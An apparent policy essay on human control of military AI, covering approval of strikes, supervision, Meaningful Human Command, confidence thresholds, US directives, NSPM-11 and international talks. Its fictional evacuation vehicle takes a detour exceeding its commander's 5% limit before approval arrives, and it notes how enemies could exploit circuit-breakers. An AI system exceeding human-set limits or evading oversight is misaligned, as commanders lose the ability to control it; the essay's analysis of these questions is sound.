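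Requiring a person to approve each attack lets them refuse one because of what is happening that day. The requirement is also easy to write into law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the US defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A separate proposal in July would require a human to make the final decision on lethal force, according to *美国国会希望限制人工智能在使用致命武器决策中的作用* (2026), a summary of an Axios story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. For the first five years, commanders would also have to use information gathered without AI to confirm any target that AI proposed. Missile defence would be exempt.

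The main danger is nominal approval, where a person gives the required consent without exercising judgement. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, notes that time pressure and complexity can make military oversight more formal than meaningful. The 20-second reviews alleged in Gaza would be an example, if the allegation is true.

An approver needs enough time, evidence that doesn't all come from the same software, and the freedom to say no. The July proposal addresses the need for separate evidence, but at half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets against raw recordings would occupy about 63 analysts for an eight-hour shift. A large force could manage this, but it would lose some of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

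Human approval can also introduce errors. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate readings of the airliner's height and still shot it down. Requiring human approval can prevent a machine's mistake only if the person approving is reasonably good at recognising one.

### Supervision with a power to stop

With a person on the loop instead of in it, one supervisor can watch several machines, and none of them has to wait for approval. This works well when mistakes develop slowly. If a drone spends an hour searching a valley, its operator has many chances to notice it drifting towards a village.

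Human supervision works badly when mistakes develop fast. A drone diving at 50 metres per second from 300 metres away will hit its target in six seconds. If the operator needs four seconds to recognise a school bus and the radio link adds another, there is one second to spare. An operator watching two drones has probably used up that second already, and one whose link the enemy is jamming cannot stop the drone at all. Wood and Rebera add that supervisors may not understand the system well enough to intervene, or may trust it too much. They conclude that being in or on the loop does not ensure meaningful control.

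Supervisors may also stop a machine when it is acting correctly. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes flight-testing collaborative combat aircraft, the US Air Force's uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. A test pilot's instinct is to stop when a machine does something surprising, but the new software's surprising behavior can be correct.

Suppose these jets surprise their supervisors 50 times, 40 times with good manoeuvres and ten times with faults. Stopping all 50 is worthwhile only if the average fault does more than four times as much harm as the average good manoeuvre does good. That might well be true if a fault could cause a mid-air collision.

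Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for judging such surprises. It would rate a task by how hard it is for the software instead of for a person, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the supervisor can spare. The plan is sensible, but an enemy will try to create situations that nobody tested, and the probabilities will be rough until the aircraft have flown many more missions. Until then, supervisors should probably stop the machine if they are in doubt and people could die, and be more tolerant when only the machine is at risk.

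### Meaningful human control

Advocates of meaningful human control ask what a person can actually know and do, not just where that person sits in the loop. There is no agreed definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe four elements that most versions share, although they want to replace the idea:

- Operators have enough training and clear, reliable information to make informed decisions.
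- They can change or stop what the system is doing, with enough time to understand the situation first.
- Designers have tested the system thoroughly, and it behaves predictably and reliably.
- People are accountable for the system at every point from its design to its retirement.

An officer who approves a strike in eight seconds, having seen only the word "launcher", is in the loop but lacks at least the first two elements of the standard. The standard is therefore more useful to an investigator than a rule that only requires someone to press a button. The ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on 18 November, calls on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

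The phrase's vagueness is a weakness, because governments can endorse it while disagreeing about how much time or information is enough. Hepworth and colleagues object on more practical grounds that continuous supervision requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it gives up much of the speed autonomy was supposed to provide. They find it paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then limit them so that a person can always step in.

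This objection is strong against versions that require constant supervision. It is weaker against the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, which leaves some room for users to set tight limits on targets, area and time before activation. For example, a ship's captain might allow the guns to fire for two hours, and only at fast objects that come within five kilometres and are outside any civilian air route. The captain would have decided much about what the guns could hit, without approving each burst.

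### Meaningful Human Command

Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat capable machines somewhat as they treat subordinate officers. Western armies already practise mission command, the German arrangement Boyd favoured, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose the method. Under their proposal, Meaningful Human Command, a machine would have similar freedom within a human commander's intent. The philosopher S. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a related proposal, in which commanders give instructions ahead of time, much as patients do in advance care directives.

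The 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier needs surgery and aircraft cannot reach the area, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers a fast but exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must also notify the commander and make a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the travel time.

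The vehicle first slows down because it is raising dust. Slowing down adds 2% to 3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through at first, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message and approves when the vehicle is partway along the detour.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, the military term for acting independently within a commander's intent. It was probably the right choice for the patient, because waiting for a reply could have been fatal, while the difference between 5% and 7% of a 40-minute journey is only 48 seconds. But such a small difference also makes this an easy case.

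In an armed version, the commander might have allowed an attack that put at most five civilians at risk, and the vehicle might have found seven near the target. Approval after the strike would not help those civilians. Orders to machines would therefore need to separate preferences, which the machine may relax when it loses contact, from limits it must never exceed. A human subordinate can often tell the two apart without being told, but it would be unsafe to assume that software can.

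Meaningful Human Command works better under jamming than constant supervision does, and it fits the way armies already assign responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues say that people remain accountable through the chain of command. They also admit that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, since a machine cannot trust anyone. A machine also cannot face a court martial, so one person would have to answer for certifying it and another for giving it the mission. If only the unit as a whole were accountable, each person could blame the others.

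James Giordano and Elise Annett defend a similar division in *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026). They use the term "cognitive compression" for the shrinking time between sensing and acting, which makes it hard for anyone to intervene. They propose that commanders direct combined networks of people and machines, while intent and moral accountability stay human. A commander's intent has to be more precise when there is less time to correct it, so the proposal depends heavily on judgement that people exercise beforehand.

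### From the OODA loop to "Predict-Act"

In *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), Sam White of the US Army War College gives the fullest recent account of deciding beforehand. White argues that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line in three stages.

In the first, software combines observing and orienting into recognition. The F-35 fighter, for instance, merges data from its radar, cameras and radio links into one picture on the pilot's visor, so the pilot can recognise a threat and react. The sequence becomes recognise, decide, act. In the second, software anticipates what an enemy may do, for example by estimating where it will build defences, and the sequence becomes anticipate, decide, act. In the third, which White calls "Predict-Act", the software calculates one outcome and a confidence score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the system acts without waiting for a human decision.

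White wants "humans before the loop", who choose in advance the conditions under which a machine may act. Commanders would require near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. Specialist teams would try to deceive the systems before an enemy did. Automatic circuit-breakers would interrupt the process, filters would warn commanders of possible deception, and the default response to uncertainty would be defensive or passive. White would also have staffs reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind randomly chosen machine-made plans.

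A simple calculation shows why the threshold should vary. A ship's software detects something that may be a missile. If it is a missile and the ship holds fire, 100 sailors will die. If it is something else and the ship fires, *L* other people will die. If only deaths count and the interceptor always works, the ship should fire when the probability of a missile is greater than *L* / (*L* + 100).

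| Deaths caused by a wrong shot | Confidence needed before firing |
|---|---|
| 5, in a small aircraft | About 5% |
| 200, in an airliner | About 67% |
| 10,000, if the shot starts a war | About 99% |

The numbers are crude. Letting a real missile hit the ship could also start a war, which would lower the last threshold. But choosing any threshold requires weighing such outcomes, so a commander who lets an engineer set the number also lets the engineer decide how to weigh them.

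A threshold protects against uncertainty only when the software's score reflects that uncertainty. A 99% score should mean that about 99 in 100 contacts with that score are missiles. Engineers can check this against past flights, but not against a decoy that an enemy has kept secret. If the software gives the decoy a 99.9% chance of being a missile, raising the threshold from 67% to 99% makes no difference. White recognises that systems trained on past data cannot foresee "Black Swan" events, so the proposal also includes testing and circuit-breakers.

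A circuit-breaker could, for example, suspend automatic fire after five launches in a minute or when two sensors disagree, without identifying the fault. But an enemy who discovered the rule could trigger it on purpose and attack during the pause. Holding fire is a safe default for a state deciding whether to attack a neighbour, but not for a ship with missiles ten seconds from impact.

White's examples also cover two different kinds of prediction. The Phalanx gun and Iron Dome calculate where an object already in flight will go, whereas predicting an attack in order to strike first requires judging the enemy's intentions. Success at the first task is poor evidence that software can do the second. The fielded systems therefore show that Predict-Act already exists in air defence, but not that whole headquarters are close to adopting it.

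Bill Ault, commenting below the article, objected that a merged picture improves observation but doesn't replace Boyd's orientation, which includes the willingness to discard a mistaken model. He added that a confidence score reflects choices about data and labels that people made months or years earlier. This makes White's warning more serious, because under Predict-Act much of the orientation takes place before anyone has seen the situation. The people who prepare the system therefore need some way to revise their assumptions once the fighting starts.

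### The case for more machine authority

Some writers would give machines more authority wherever they outperform people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that autonomous weapons could be more reliable ethical agents than soldiers because a machine doesn't fear for its own survival, and so could wait longer before deciding that an approaching car was a threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the strongest version of the argument, that restricting autonomous weapons becomes ethically problematic if they would kill fewer innocent people. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes a similar argument that robots might reduce war crimes.

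Anyone who values human involvement mainly for its results should accept this argument if the evidence supports it. But the evidence would have to cover the whole war, not only individual strikes. If people hit the wrong target in 4% of strikes and software in 2%, then 1,000 strikes would produce 40 mistakes with people and 20 with software. If the software also made attacks so much easier that the force carried out 3,000 of them, there would be 60 mistakes, and civilians would be worse off even though the software erred half as often per strike.

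Wood and Rebera are more cautious. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They think a commander should avoid opaque systems, whose workings users cannot follow, unless doing without them would exhaust the judgement needed for other decisions. Suppose a commander can make 40 careful decisions in a night and expects to face 30 about ground forces and 60 about incoming drones. Letting software handle the drones would leave enough judgement for the ground forces, but Wood and Rebera would want the commander to look first for simpler software or a subordinate who could help.

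A tired commander has to judge how tired they are, which is difficult. Wood and Rebera think this takes honesty and courage, and would withhold opaque systems from officers who lack such qualities. Even an honest officer may misjudge their own condition after a night without sleep, so it would help to agree beforehand on the workload at which software takes over. Wood and Rebera insist that no rule can replace judgement here, but accept that rules can make an officer reconsider a hasty judgement.

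They also hold that a machine can take over a person's task but never the responsibility for it. Responsibility may move from the gunner to the officer who switched on the automatic mode, and the force should decide explicitly whether it does before anything goes wrong. This answers part of Sparrow's worry, but it doesn't address objections like Heyns's to the machine having any role in killing.

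### Will people still have the skill to oversee machines?

Every position that keeps a person involved assumes that the person is competent. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that relying on AI weakens this competence. They focus on what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp an unclear situation quickly and as a whole. Officers develop it by making many decisions themselves. If they spend years accepting recommendations instead, they may still have the authority to overrule the software but no longer know when to use it.

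The argument is plausible because most skills fade without practice. It also suggests that better software could make oversight harder, since officers would get less practice and the remaining errors would be more difficult to spot. However, the evidence Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite is mostly about deference, not the loss of skill. In research they report, people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice far less often, so the rate depends on the people and the task. Neither figure measures how an officer's judgement changes over ten years.

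A long-term study could follow officers who use planning software every day and similar officers who regularly plan without it, then test both groups without the software. In the meantime, some unaided practice seems worthwhile. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to teach officers to explain their reasoning in records that others can examine, to challenge one another's conclusions, and to keep methods that work without computers. White's random checks of machine-made plans would serve the same purpose.

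Training should probably include practice in both doing a task and supervising it, because the two are not quite the same. An officer who can plan an excellent supply route by hand may still fail to notice that a program has ignored a damaged bridge.

### Three decisions compared

The positions look most different when they apply to decisions with different amounts of time and different stakes.

| Position | Intercepting a missile | Striking a building | Starting a campaign |
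|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every use | Often too slow | Works if the approver has time and separate evidence | Necessary, but one signature is not enough |
| Supervision with a power to stop | May prevent a second wrong shot, rarely the first | Often too late once the weapon is in flight | Cannot undo the first attack |
| Meaningful human control | An informed crew limits when and where the system fires | An informed person examines the target | Leaders understand the analysis and can reject it |
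| Meaningful Human Command | The commander says what to protect and what never to hit | Software may plan the route, but not relax civilian limits | Software may plan parts, but people set the purpose |
| Judgement beforehand | Fits well | Can exclude sites, but not foresee who will be inside | Commits a country before it knows the circumstances |
| More machine authority | Strong case if tests show fewer errors | Suits narrow checks, such as the age of an image | No accepted measure of a right answer |

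When a missile is half a minute away, a crew may not have time to approve each shot. Automation also raises comparatively few moral objections here, because a missile has no dignity to violate and the officer who activates the system can take responsibility for doing so. The serious risk is that the object is not a missile, as with the people Patriot crews killed by mistake. People should therefore set limits that keep the system away from known air routes, and switch off automatic fire when the threat has passed. They should also be able to interrupt it at the first sign of a fault.

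A building usually stays where it is, so the best reason for approving a strike quickly, that the target may move, doesn't apply. Noel Sharkey, another critic of autonomous weapons, distinguishes an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. If the target is near a school, software might solve the easy problem by choosing the munition likely to kill the fewest children. The hard problem is whether the military advantage justifies any attack there. A person should decide this after looking at a recent image and at evidence the software did not select. If enemy troops are firing rockets from the building, the review may have to take minutes instead of hours, but the reviewer must still decide whether an attack is justified.

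Leaders rarely decide to start a campaign, and they usually have days or weeks to consider it. Software can help them compare supply plans or look for weaknesses in their own assumptions, but it cannot settle whether the aim is worth the deaths, and there are too few comparable wars to test its forecasts. A person will almost certainly sign the order, so the more realistic danger is that leaders choose among plans that all rest on the same hidden assumption. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that system design can conceal political choices in this way and weaken accountability for them. Leaders could ask a separate team to prepare options without the software, including not fighting.

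These decisions can also affect one another. If a country lets its air defences fire across a border automatically, a false alarm could start the fighting before the government has made a decision. Keeping the decision to go to war with political leaders therefore means limiting where the fastest systems may fire.

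## What do current rules require of the human?

Existing rules are clearer about who is responsible for an attack than about what that person must do before approving it. The main US policy on autonomous weapons requires that they allow for human judgement, but it does not require a human decision on every strike. It also does not cover most software that recommends targets. The law of war binds whoever decides on an attack, whether or not they use AI. In November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but they have not decided whether these will be binding. No treaty deals specifically with cognitive warfare, though older laws prohibit some of its methods.

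### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Most of the duties in the directive apply before any attack. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. Operators need training, a display they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon could meet all these conditions without anyone approving its individual targets.

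The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats at the UN described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. That is reasonable up to a point, since a ship's crew facing missiles can't follow the same procedure as a staff studying a farm. But the directive sets no minimum for either case, so an investigator would find it hard to show that a commander had used too little judgement.

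Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. He said someone would always be accountable, but how people contribute would change.

### Which weapons need senior review?

Unless exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The examples below are invented, but their categories come from the directive.

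| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a launcher an operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone sent to attack one particular column of tanks | No | The column is a "specific target group" that an operator selected |
| Drone that searches a valley for any launcher | Yes | The operator chose a type of target, not a particular one |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while its crew supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects |
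| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers near the hull | Yes | The exemption covers objects, not people |
| Drone that jams enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

The boundary between the second and third examples can shift during an attack. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a swarm of drones is launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks. If they may, drones that needed no senior review would be doing much the same job as a weapon that requires it.

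The directive doesn't ban offensive, fully autonomous weapons and gives them a route to approval, so Just Security's reading that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapons seems too strong. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon has used either route. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. In 2023, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the process for any particular system.

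### Why most decision support falls outside

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It therefore does not seem to cover a program on a headquarters server that recommends targets, even if the recommendation leads directly to a strike. It does cover similar software inside a weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator.

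The directive would require engineers to test the program that flagged the vehicle beside the farm to its standards if the program ran on an armed drone, but probably not if it ran on a server and sent the same label to the same officer. A lawyer could still argue that some command software counts as part of a weapon system, which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as a weapon together with the related equipment it needs.

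Just Security says the next version should settle where to place AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Like Bondar and Mande, it says autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons.

### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It keeps commanders accountable but does not specify how much human judgement the new directive should require.

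The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive as of early December 2026. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some rules may stay secret even if the Pentagon releases the update. The 2023 version is therefore the best public guide to US policy, though it may no longer be in force.

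NSPM-11 also withdrew the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Congress has separately adopted a policy of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, so the withdrawal alone does not give software control of those decisions.

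Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned the short deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the signing. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. The letter also raised the possibility that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming people in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. This would be cognitive warfare under the broad definition, because its real target would be the ally's decision.

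The new command that will lead the Pentagon's use of such weapons should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It could start work before Congress has decided what powers it should have, because the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities to it if Congress does not pass the legislation the Pentagon wants.

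### Targeting doctrine and the Senate bill

The Pentagon also approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises a Bloomberg report based on the internal document. Under the existing procedures, a person starts each action, but the new doctrine describes systems in which AI could start some steps under a person's supervision.

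A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets. That may be true, but a program could still search for a target, open a file on it and request more drone video, all unprompted, before a person authorised the strike. The program would then have determined which of many possible targets people spent their time on. How much this matters depends on which steps the doctrine lets AI start, and the public reports don't list them.

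A Senate committee approved a defence bill that includes Senator Mark Kelly's amendment on "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill refers to human judgement without defining it, and adds duties to test systems and report incidents. Both houses must pass the same text before a president can sign it, and this language had apparently not become law by early December.

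Putting even a vague standard into law would make a difference, because the Pentagon can change its own directive but not a statute. The reporting duty might matter more than the standard, since outsiders now depend on leaks to learn what went wrong. But making someone responsible for a strike is a weak safeguard on its own. The officers who approved the strike on the Minab school were presumably responsible for it, but that did not lead anyone to check a recent satellite image.

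### May a supplier set limits?

AI developers could set their own limits by contract, but in 2026 the Pentagon moved to stop them. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

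Other companies accepted similar terms. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put advanced AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", as Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports. NSPM-11 went further in June, requiring that no company be able to disable a system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

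The case for the Pentagon is that elected governments should decide how armed forces fight, and that a company could endanger soldiers by switching off software during a battle. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the other side, treating the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that a company could no longer withdraw a model on its own, even over safety concerns.

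The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Switching off a program during an operation is dangerous, and the government has a strong case for preventing it. A limit both sides agree on before the contract begins does not carry that danger. If a company believes its model is too unreliable to choose targets, its limit is like the maximum speed a manufacturer sets for an aircraft. The Pentagon could reply that it should decide from its own tests whether the model is reliable enough. If the company's objection is moral, it is asking for a say in military policy, and the government can fairly answer that voters did not choose it.

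"Lawful use" also leaves a lot undecided. Legal experts told CNN that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI can help in the process that leads to a strike.

### International commitments

The broadest international statement is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It applies to military AI in general, so it covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states say they will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems within well-defined purposes, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also say they will train the people who use or approve these systems to avoid automation bias, a problem few other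 rules mention.

The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Its first version, from February 2023, called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that states endorsed in November left this out.

Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban for ethical reasons. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Instead, on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing rules, gave experts two years to draft a text, and left its legal status open. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. The convention works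 by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

The main powers also disagree about which weapons the rules should cover. In a working paper of July 2022, China separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, which it wants to ban. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention for its whole mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do things its makers did not expect. The paper seems to require a weapon to meet all five conditions, and almost none would. For example, a munition that hunted for radars by itself would not be banned as long as someone could stop it.

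Russia asks for less, arguing in its working papers that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. A definition it proposed in 2019 excludes munitions, so a drone built to destroy itself on impact might not count as an autonomous weapon.

In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other weapons with autonomous functions. Their proposal offers more protection than the Chinese one because a stop button alone would not exempt a weapon from regulation. The ban would still be narrow, since few armed forces want weapons that operate outside their own chain of command. British policy uses a phrase closer to the American one. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the UK requires "appropriate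 human oversight" and seeks meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

### One recommendation, one officer

Suppose a program on a US headquarters server flags the vehicle beside the farm as a launcher and recommends that an aircraft strike it with a guided missile. An officer looks at the recommendation for 40 seconds and approves it.

The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, so Directive 3000.09 governs its design and testing but does not require a senior review. The directive probably does not cover the program. The officer still has the three duties in attack, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target. Forty seconds may have been too little if there were 35 minutes to spare and a radar image was available, but it may have been enough if the launcher was about to fire.

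| Question | What published US rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Commanders remain accountable | How to divide blame with those who built or bought the program |
| Must someone verify the target? | Yes, as far as feasible | A minimum time, or evidence from a separate source |
| Must anyone test the program? | Yes, under NSPM-11 | The highest acceptable error rate |
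| Can investigators trace how it works? | The Pentagon's AI principles call for auditable methods | Whether to record what the officer opened and for how long |
| How may it rank the options? | The result must comply with the law of war | How many minutes of delay a civilian's safety is worth, and which options it may omit |

Unpublished doctrine or a unit's own orders may fill some of these gaps. For example, a commander could require two sources for every building. But outsiders cannot check such orders, and another commander could drop them the next day.

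Published rules also do not limit how many recommendations an officer may review in an hour. Because the law applies to each attack separately, an officer could approve 90 targets in an hour, spending 40 seconds on each, without any single approval being obviously unlawful. A workload limit would address this problem more directly than another statement about responsibility.

### What law limits cognitive warfare?

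Most deception in war is legal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, so the launcher crew may set out plywood copies. The protocol prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming protection under the law of war, for example by pretending to surrender. It also prohibits violence, or threats of violence, whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A similar rule for civil wars would cover insurgents who killed village leaders mainly to frighten residents into fleeing, but not false rumours that contained no threat.

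Attacks on the nervous system are easier to classify. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of toxic chemicals as a method of warfare even if they incapacitate people only temporarily. It would therefore be illegal to confuse a headquarters staff with a drug, though confusing them just as badly with a forged report would usually be a lawful ruse.

In peacetime, international law forbids states to intervene coercively in one another's affairs. In a 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essential element of unlawful intervention. Persuasion, even when dishonest, is often not coercive, so an adversary who sent misleading messages to 800 dockers in the port example might break no clear international rule. Corrupting the program that schedules the cranes would be easier to challenge because it interferes directly with how the port works. It would also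 be a crime under most countries' laws.

Domestic law sometimes goes further. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. But the act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

US law bars covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. NSPM-11 also bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. If the port is American, these rules give the dockers some protection from their own government, but they do little to protect dockers in another country from an American agency that wants to influence them.
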